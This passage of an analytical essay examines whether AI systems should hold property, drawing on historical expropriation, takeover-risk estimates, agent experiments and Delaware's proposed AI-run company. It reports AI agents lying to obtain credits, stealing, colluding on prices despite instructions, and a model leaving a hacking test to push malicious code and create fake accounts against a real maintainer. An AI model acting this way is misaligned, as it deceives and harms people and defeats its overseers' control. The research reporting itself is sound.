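| Indian princes under the British | Order and loyalty | Yes, to govern | Most of their states after 1858 |
| Cherokees | Farmland and gold | No | Land further west |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Pasture | No | Almost nothing |

How much the stronger side needed the owners explains these five cases better than the difference in sophistication between the two sides. Wolfe makes a similar argument about colonies, where settlers who wanted land rather than local labour had reason to get rid of the people living on it. Assadi thinks expropriation tends to go further when the difference in sophistication is larger. This fits Tasmania, but Russian peasants took almost everything from landlords who were richer and better educated.

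Idle human owners would be in the same position as the landlords. Assadi could reply that AIs might expect a more capable group to replace them within a few years, which none of the groups that took this property did. That expectation would be a new reason for restraint, but there is no clear historical test of it.

Owners can also fall behind without anyone taking anything from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that industrialists started with much less than Britain's landowners and quickly overtook them, because factories paid better than land. Suppose humans and AIs each own half of all wealth, and human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while AI wealth grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years, humans own about 1.4 per cent of the total. They are richer than before, but AIs can outbid them for anything scarce.

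Even if humans kept everything they legally owned, new laws could also take away things that nobody had thought of as property. A commenter on Hanson's later post imagined trillions of AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes their machines. They would subsidise people already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price.

### How much time there would be

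Assadi accepts that fear of being next would not restrain a single AI that could quickly overtake the rest of the world, because it would need nobody else's work and have no rival to fear. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In the AXRP interview he also gave a separate estimate of the risk of a disaster such as human extinction: roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. A sudden takeover by one AI accounts for much of that risk.

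His estimate of the chance of an explosion draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the speed of research. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 2, the next two take about eight and a half months and six months. If r is 0.5, they take two years and four years.

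Assadi thought there was about an even chance that r had been above 1 in recent AI research, while companies were adding chips and data. He expected research to pay off less if the number of chips stayed fixed and AIs had to generate all their own data, so he lowered his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent.

AI research has since accelerated. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most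 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

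These reports don't directly refute Assadi's estimate of what would happen without more chips, because Anthropic was adding chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers. That would support Assadi's view that chips matter a great deal.

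But his argument about property depends on AIs having time to get jobs, build up savings and come to rely on courts before they become strong enough to do without humans. If the AI Futures Project is right, they may have only a year or two, and legislatures seldom create a new class of owners that quickly. Assadi's low estimate for a software explosion is less reassuring than it sounds, because rapid progress from adding more chips could also leave too little time.

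Granting AIs these rights might slow development. A company that had to pay its AIs wages would train a new one only if it expected the AI to hand back enough money to cover the cost. Assadi calls this a pause that takes effect only if AIs are hard to align, meaning hard to train to want what their makers intend. Filan objected that a company able to make its AIs give up their wages could presumably make them safe without property rights. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift from the first ones' values, and that humans would then need the law's protection.

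### How many AIs would count as separate

Speed matters less if many AIs advance together. Filan asked about one AI that pulled ahead slowly and about twenty that advanced very fast. Assadi thought either case would be more dangerous than many AIs advancing slowly, but less dangerous than one AI advancing fast.

Assadi's argument requires AIs that want different things and could lose their property to one another. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any number of copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI. By that measure, a billion copies of one model would not make humans any safer, because none of them would fear being robbed by the others. Several companies' models would not help much either if they agreed to build a common successor.

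The more such AIs there are, the more likely it also is that one will start taking human property. Filan imagined that each had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one starting would be about 39 per cent with 100 AIs and more than 99 per cent with 1,000.

Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Sekatskaya relies on similar policing to stop an AI from seizing power, but other AIs would have less reason to unite against one that quietly robbed only humans. Each AI might also leave the policing to the others, like a customer asked to join a boycott over someone else's loss. Hanson's shared law could reduce this problem. If AIs already paid for courts and police to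 settle their own disputes, protecting a human's savings would cost them little extra, and excluding humans would require a deliberate change to the rules.

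## How AI agents behave as traders, and how people treat them

Assadi disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about AIs far more capable than today's. Current AI agents are mostly language models (programs trained to predict text) that developers have given tools, a memory and a goal. Researchers have watched these agents in simulated towns, in games about sharing and in a few markets with real goods.

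### Towns where nobody punishes theft

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early test, took its setting from Hobbes. It gave agents food and land, and each day an agent could farm, trade or fight others for their possessions. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a single ruler and mostly kept the peace. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about Hobbes, so the agents may have been acting out a familiar story.

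A larger trial, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations. The agents could talk, vote, write laws and give one another credits, which they needed to keep running. They could also punch one another, burn down buildings and steal credits. The rules forbade these acts, along with deception and hoarding, but breaking them brought no penalty. Four of the towns each used a different company's model, and the fifth mixed all four.

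| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude agents stole nothing in 15 days without police, which looks like the dispositional respect for property that an upload would inherit from its human original. But they had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the town's ledger showed it still had some.

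Incentives may partly explain this. Researchers who later studied the town's logs concluded that crime gained the criminal nothing of value. The Claude agents therefore gave up little by not stealing other agents' credits, whereas begging under false pretences could bring in credits. The trial does not show whether they would still have refrained from theft if it had been profitable.

Agents' behaviour also seemed to depend on which other agents they lived with. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, including 20 of the 24 thefts. A Claude agent committed two of the other thefts. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in a town of their own, but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. That is possible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the figures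 come from one run of each town.

Agents in these towns were also bad at keeping bargains. In the Grok town, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, only two trades for votes went through and no bribe did. Sometimes the promised payment never arrived, and sometimes the other agent voted the wrong way or gave the money back. These were corrupt deals, so they are weak evidence about how agents would treat an ordinary sale. But they resemble the unenforced sale in Salib and Goldstein's model, where each side does best by letting the other go first.

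Altruism did not always make up for a lack of rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), experimenters set up agents to be either altruistic or selfish and had them harvest a shared resource. With smaller models, selfish groups often survived longer, and altruistic agents sometimes took so little that they starved. Hume thought that people who loved others as much as themselves would need no property, but these agents still needed some way of knowing how much each of them should take.

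### Punishing an agent

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and added penalties. They used only Grok agents, because the Grok town had been the most violent. Any victim or witness could report a crime. If the evidence supported the report, the offender lost influence, which determined how much an agent earned from work.

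In one version, reports succeeded about as often as Australian police take action over similar crimes. In the other, a signed record of every action determined whether a report succeeded. With the record, 36 of 39 reports succeeded, compared with 21 of 50 without it, and agents committed fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs. But agents that received penalties kept committing crimes, with a median of one simulated hour between a penalty and the same agent's next crime.

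One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Anchor is therefore a poor guide to how most agents would respond to punishment. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. Certain proof may have deterred them, or they may have been responding to the statement in their prompt that a reported crime "is always proven".

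The penalties were also too small. In a rough calculation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been only about 69 points. An offender that cared only about its influence would have carried on. For intimidation to lose influence on average, the agents would have had to report and prove more than 38 per cent of cases.

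Agents in the simulated town had a reason not to speak up for a neighbour, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. By contrast, Ben risked only a month's purchase when he boycotted the seller who had cheated Anna.

Another experiment divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them, the host, run the town's computer. When the host was honest, nobody committed a crime, because the computer refused every attempt. When the experimenters made the host cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 false reports it invented. The same tricks failed when every organisation checked the record for itself. Hyland-Wood and his co-authors designed the technology behind that shared record, and the agents had no way to attack it. The result still illustrates the danger to a digital mind when the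 organisation that runs its computer also judges its complaints.

The victims hardly defended themselves, unlike David Friedman's householder, who spends more than five dollars a week to stop a neighbour who demands five. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from three on the first, although the host had upheld none. But they retaliated no more often than they had under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, though the rules allowed it. They may have trusted the promise, still in their prompt, that the record would prove any crime they reported.

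Simpler games give mixed results on punishment. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, so each player gains by letting others contribute. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with people who had played such a game. When players could pay to punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The agents also showed almost no tendency to retaliate against players who had punished them.

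*PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment in which better reasoning did not make agents more cooperative. The agents chose between a group that punished freeloaders and a group that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, chose the group without punishment and exploited it. If this pattern holds more widely, a party that respects enforced property rights out of calculation may also look for places where nobody enforces them.

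Agents also punish differently depending on the model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a giving game in which Claude agents used costly punishment sparingly and ended up slightly better off, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment it reviews, agents could punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the experimenters told the agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and the agents that punished cheats were punished for it.

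All these games are weaker tests than the human experiments in Rome, where the students could take their winnings home. The tokens a language model wins have value to it only because the prompt assigns them value, and its training data probably included descriptions of the game. An agent that punishes a cheat may be defending its interests, or only writing what people in such experiments usually do.

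### Deals that bind

Agents seem to do better when something enforces their agreements. Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues showed this in 2022 with simple learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to earn more reward and don't use language. The agents could sign contracts that automatically moved reward between them depending on what each did. For example, an agent that took too much from a shared resource could have to give some of its reward to the others. Agents that would otherwise have ruined the resource learned to preserve it, because under the contract they earned more reward by taking less.

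Later tests with language models support the same conclusion. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CoopEval, which found that contracts and mediators were far better at getting agents to cooperate than repeated dealing or reputation. In a separate market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than both costly punishment and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

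Such a mediator works like the third party that could have held the payment for the shipping company's 500 hours. The agents don't need to care about the future or about one another, because neither side can keep both the goods and the money. But, like a deposit, it doesn't protect against a thief who never meant to trade.

Agents sometimes settle disputes without any guarantee. In one of Anthropic's experiments, also cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, groups of agents with incompatible goals fought over the same ground, and some resorted to sabotage. In one case the agents held a tournament to decide whose approach performed best, and the losers stood down. The result gave them the kind of visible difference that decides contests in Maynard Smith and Parker's model, although the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

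### Buying and selling for people

Markets with real money have tested agents' competence more than their honesty. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money, claimed at one point to be human, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. The second phase used newer models and added shops in New York and London. The business made a profit, according to The Decoder, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal mistakes.

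By December 2025 agents could run a market among themselves. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a budget of 100 dollars. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

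The agents never held the goods, so nobody had to rely on them to keep their word. The people who did hold the goods were colleagues who had agreed beforehand to honour the deals and would see one another at work the next day. The trial therefore shows that agents can reach agreements people are willing to carry out, but not whether agents would carry them out themselves.

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, traded for some people and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 traded for others. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same one for $65. When Opus was the seller, the average price was $24.18 if the buyer was Haiku and $18.63 if the buyer was also Opus. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness.

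A person whose agent bargains badly can lose property without any theft, through a series of voluntary sales under valid contracts that give no reason to complain. Telling the agent to bargain harder made no measurable difference, so the remedy may be to pay for a better model, which not everyone will be able to afford.

Larger markets offer more opportunities for underhanded dealing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that the businesses' agents could manipulate the customers' agents. They also cite an Anthropic study which found that price-setting agents colluded despite instructions not to, and that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. That tendency supports the suspicion that protection firms managed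 by copies of one digital mind could collude easily.

None of these traders owned anything. Claudius's profits belonged to Anthropic, and the money and goods in Project Deal belonged to the employees. The nearest thing to an exception was a joke in which one employee told her agent it could spend up to five dollars on a present for itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. Claude cannot stop anyone from playing with them, so it lacks the right to exclude others, which Schmidtz compares to the trunk of a tree, with the other property rights as its branches.

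This leaves the main arguments for AI property rights untested. Assadi's argument requires agents to have savings they fear losing, and an agent that keeps nothing has none. In Salib and Goldstein's argument, agents keep the peace because they gain from future trade, but such an agent's gains go to somebody else. A fair test would let agents keep their earnings for months and spend them on goals of their own, then give them a chance to take something from a human without being caught. The test would be risky, because an agent that failed it would already have resources to misuse.

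### Other people's software

In July 2026 an agent interfered with the property of people who had no part in the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), the model went beyond the simulation, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt did no real-world harm.

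Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when it detected unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

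The maintainer was a stranger to the agent, with no contract or past dealings between them, and the agent had no reason to expect punishment. So only a disposition to leave other people's things alone could have protected the project.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the project was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but its reasons did not justify the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The studies of children's judgements about toys left open whether a mind that knows who owns something will leave it alone, and here a model that could identify the harm often attacked anyway.

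In some other cases, the models had a better excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models entered outsiders' systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare, although in most of those transcripts the model would have had no opportunity to cause one.

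In replays of the AISI incident cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, newer Claude models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the original model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop comes from better training or a greater awareness of being tested. The answer matters to human owners because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test offers them little protection outside tests.

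Not every developer's newest model has improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier ones. The tests were simulated and ran without the filters that normally block hacking, so they measured what the model would attempt rather than what the public version could do. More capable models evidently do not automatically respect outsiders' property.

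### How people treat cooperative machines

People's treatment of AI agents gives some idea of how secure an agent's property would be. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games that offered a choice between self-interest and mutual benefit. Participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, yet cooperated less with them when doing so served their own interests, and only then. They felt guilty about exploiting a human but not about exploiting a machine.

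The participants treated the machine as people treat a resource that nobody owns. Distrust cannot explain this, because they expected the machine to cooperate and took advantage of it. Hostility does not seem to explain it either, since they did not hurt the machine when they had nothing to gain. The managers who cancelled the shipping agent's hours might be honest with human contractors and still feel that they had done nothing wrong.

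The employees who talked Claudius into selling cubes at a loss behaved similarly, though they were partly testing it for fun. Anthropic bore the shop's losses, which shows that exploiting a machine can also hurt the person or firm behind it.

This attitude varies between countries. In a 2025 study, Karpus and others had people in the United States and Japan play two of these games. Americans cooperated much less with artificial agents than with humans, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, while Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting either. In *Philosophy*, a summary from his university, LMU Munich, Karpus describes the American and European attitude: "cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings". The Japanese results suggest that upbringing or culture can extend people's restraint to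 machines, even if the machines feel nothing.

Small changes in presentation may also affect how people treat an AI. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that people's willingness to cooperate with an AI depended partly on the gender experimenters assigned it. Such a label is not evidence of whether the AI has interests to respect. If people's restraint depends on such labels, a developer could win more protection for its agents by making them seem human, while an agent with a stronger claim to protection could get none because it had a plain name.

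Researchers use laboratory games to measure what people do when they can gain from a machine, and surveys to find out what rights people think it should have. In 2020, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked internet users about eleven possible rights for AI and robots, including rights to hold assets and make contracts. Respondents mostly opposed such rights but supported protecting machines from cruelty. This is close to Hume's position on creatures too weak to resist.

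Respondents became more favourable after reading either about other non-human holders of rights or corrections of common misconceptions about legal rights. So some of the opposition may have come from thinking that only people can have rights, rather than from a settled view about AI. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT, when few respondents could have made a deal with a machine. Experience might make them more willing to let AIs own things, or give them more reasons to refuse.

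## What the law allows now, and the Delaware proposal

Under current American law, an AI system is property, like other software. It cannot own things or be a party to an agreement, as the survey respondents who opposed property and contract rights for AIs would want. Some agents run businesses anyway. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna manages the stock, sets prices and hires employees. Legally, those employees work for the person or company behind the shop, who also owns the stock and the takings.

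### Contracts that no human has read

Software has been able to form contracts in the United States for about 25 years. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under this law, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or looked at its terms. E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, adds that a court may not reject a contract merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

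An electronic agent can be anything from a website's checkout page to a program that negotiates prices. Despite the name, the law treats it as a tool. The model law's official comments say that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. They also say that programs may come to learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and that courts can take this into account.

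If the shipping company's agent rents storage from another firm's agent at three in the morning, the contract is between the two firms, and the shipping company has to pay even if nobody there wanted the storage. Whether the promise of 500 hours was binding depends on who supplied the agent. If a software firm did, the shipping company's contract was probably with that firm, which could sue for the missing 400 hours. But if the shipping company was running the agent itself, it made the promise to its own tool, so there was no contract.

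Mistakes are harder to deal with, because the legal outcome often depends on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault at a currency exchange had led a trading program to sell ether for about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. Its right to do so depended partly on whether the seller had known that the buyers were mistaken. A program has no knowledge in law, so the court asked what its programmer had known, and decided that reversing the trades was a breach of contract. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent could notice and exploit a mistake that no programmer had thought about.

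The law is less settled on harm to strangers than on contracts. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to people who use AI agents. O'Keefe points out that the employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, or civil wrong. A tort requires the breach of a legal duty, and AI agents have no legal duties. A victim would therefore have to show that some human was careless or that the software was defective. This could be difficult if the developer and the user had both been careful.

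### A company with no human in it

Companies can own property, so an AI that controlled a company could control property too. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might arrange this. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only "member", the legal term for an LLC's owner. The operating agreement, the contract that governs how the company runs, requires it to act on the output of a certain program. The person then resigns, leaving the company without members. Under a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC without members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule.

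John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* that made a similar argument. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) restates the essay's conclusion that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Critics doubt that judges would let a gap in the rules on resignation create a kind of company that no legislature had considered.

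Even if the method worked, the company would own the property, not the AI. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI would have a power to sell the property without a claim to it. But no human would be entitled to the company's profits either, so this may be as close to owning property as an AI can get under present law.

An AI could also lose its owner by accident, for instance if a firm went bankrupt and its agent kept trading on a forgotten server. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* would assign such an AI to whoever had custody of it. The AI's later earnings would probably go to the same party, as under Hume's rule of accession, though the bankrupt firm's creditors might have a better claim to the earlier earnings. If nobody claims a bank balance, American states usually take it over after a few years and hold it for the owner, and none of these rules gives the money to the AI.

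Some of the forgotten agent's output might belong to nobody. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, so anyone could copy a picture the agent had made entirely by itself. By contrast, a court could award the agent's digital money to the creditors, but they could not spend it if only the agent had the key.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

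Delaware is the legal home of about 2.3 million businesses, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500. In July 2025 the state announced an AI "sandbox", which Delaware News (2025) describes as a supervised setting where firms can test new tools under temporarily lighter rules. As part of this plan, the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

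An AI agent would manage the AIC without routine human supervision. The company would have exactly one member, its owner, and could make contracts, hold property, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AIC without a member would have to dissolve, and one AIC could not be the member of another, so Bayern's method would not work. During the test, the member would also have to be a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC, so a person who wanted an AIC would first need another company to own it.

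An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware (2026) asked the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included running a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not think a company would do it. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would have to approve each AIC, and could refuse such a plan. The committee could also exempt an applicant from particular state rules if the agency that enforces them agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

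The member would have to supply enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and add more whenever it fell short. To qualify, the AIC would need to hold at least the minimum cash set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC with $120,000 in cash, $130,000 in equipment and $140,000 in debts passes, because its assets exceed its debts by $110,000. If it then loses $30,000 in cash, it fails both tests, and the member has to put in a little over $20,000.

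The agent would have to record its every action. The member would have to keep the company's records for at least two years after the test and show them to the Secretary of State on request. The public would see much less, since many of the records submitted to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

The draft also addresses the problem in *Quoine*. A court would presume that an AIC knew anything its agent had stored or could derive from its training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen, so a victim would not have to prove what a programmer knew or intended. The rule could be hard on AICs, because a language model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that it would fail to retrieve when they were relevant.

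Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose:

- who its member is, and the registration number of the test
- that the law shields the member and the company, and that Delaware does not endorse what the AIC offers
- when the test will end, and where to complain
- that any dispute will go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

The draft allows tests only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, this would let an AIC supply a shop but not sell to the shop's customers. A firm that receives the disclosures can demand a deposit or go elsewhere, but they don't help a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into.

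The Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe its member was about to break the law or harm the state's interests. The member could appeal to the committee, but the Secretary chairs it, and its decision would be final. Applicants would have to show they could terminate the agent. Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

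Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, wrote the public case for the proposal. Both have an interest in it, because Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework and Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox. They argue that a ban would fail, and that giving an autonomous system a legal form makes its conduct traceable and gives victims somebody to sue. Otherwise, they think, the business will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

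Their point about victims is good, especially where no human was careless. Their point about anonymous networks is less convincing. An operator who wants to hide is unlikely to volunteer for capital requirements and a log of every action, so the sandbox would probably attract the operators who least need supervision.

### What the agent itself would own

The member would own the legal entity that the proposal creates, although Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes it as the AI agent's own. Nothing in the draft would let the agent own anything. The agent could decide to pay money out to the member, but no provision entitles the agent to a share. When the company closed, the member would receive whatever remained after the company paid its debts.

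Suppose the agent that cleaned the customs records had been managing an AIC that belonged to a software firm. The 500 hours would then be the AIC's property or a debt owed to it, and the shipping company could not cancel them on the ground that software has no rights. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. But under the draft, only the member, here the software firm, may sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. The firm could choose not to sue if it wanted to stay on good terms with the shipping company.

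That might breach the duty of loyalty to the AIC that the draft imposes on the member. But the AIC could enforce its rights only through the member, so the member would have to sue itself. Creditors could force the member to pay in the capital it owed. The agent could do nothing, since only the company and the member could enforce the operating agreement, even though it would bind the agent whether or not the agent had signed.

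The agent could spend the AIC's funds on the company's business, including the servers it ran on, but only as long as the member allowed. The member could retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time. Lawmakers would therefore learn little from the experiment about Salib and Goldstein's claim that owning property would give AIs a reason to keep the peace.

### How far the shield would protect owners

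Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC to any limited liability company, whose owners do not automatically have to pay its debts. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker finds this protection too generous and its justification underdeveloped. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

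An AIC would need a minimum amount of capital, unlike an ordinary Delaware LLC, but the draft would give its member more protection from liability. A victim of an ordinary company can sometimes argue that the company was its owner's instrument, or acted as the owner's agent, so the owner should pay. The draft would rule out both arguments as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The member would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

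The shield could also be weaker than its supporters intend. Jenkins reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect. The clauses on capital are one reason for doubt. Suppose an AIC has 250,000 dollars and no debts, the minimum capital is 100,000, and its agent causes 5 million dollars of damage. The member does not owe the victims that money, but it must keep the AIC adequately capitalised. The AIC's liabilities count in that calculation, and creditors can enforce the duty. Taken literally, the clauses would require the member to pay in more than 4.85 million dollars.

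A court might avoid this result by limiting the duty to ordinary business losses, since the liability shield would otherwise protect the member from very little. Even if the court read the duty literally, the victims might not be compensated, because the member would itself be a company, perhaps with few assets, and its owners would have their own liability shield.

The draft also would not protect members from liability for their own conduct. If a member chose an agent knowing that it had attacked strangers' software, a victim might be able to sue the member for carelessness without relying on the AIC's liability.

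### Splitting a business into many small companies

The economic objection applies beyond Delaware's draft. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them, with very little money in each.

To illustrate how much an owner could save, suppose the owner has 1 million dollars of capital to put into a business that runs 100 agents. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing 1 million dollars of damage, independently of the others, so the expected damage is 1 million dollars a year.

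| How the owner divides the business | Capital in each company | Expected payment to victims in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | $1,000,000 | About $634,000 |
| Ten companies with 10 agents each | $100,000 | About $96,000 |
| 100 companies with one agent each | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Every row has the same agents and the same total capital, so splitting changes only how much of that capital a victim can reach. An owner who expects to pay 10,000 dollars has much less reason to prevent accidents than one who expects to pay 634,000. Most of the saving comes from the split into ten, which fits Zucca's point that even companies of a few units preserve most of the shield.

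Arbel and colleagues expect set-up costs and the courts to discourage such splitting of A-corps. Delaware's draft would charge each AIC 1,000 dollars a year in tax, or 100,000 dollars for 100 companies, which is far less than the owner saves by splitting. A minimum of 100,000 dollars of capital for each company would be a stronger deterrent, because the owner would have to put up 10 million dollars for the same 100 companies. But it would also keep out small businesses that weren't trying to evade anything. The draft would also make it harder for courts to hold owners liable, since a company that met the minimum would count as adequately capitalized even if it could cause far more damage than that capital would cover.

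The committee could refuse an applicant who wanted 100 AICs for one business, so splitting is a bigger danger for a permanent law than for the test. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all companies under common control. In the example, victims could then claim against the whole million again. A court would have to find out who controlled each company, which would be harder if the owners used nominees or registered the companies in different countries.

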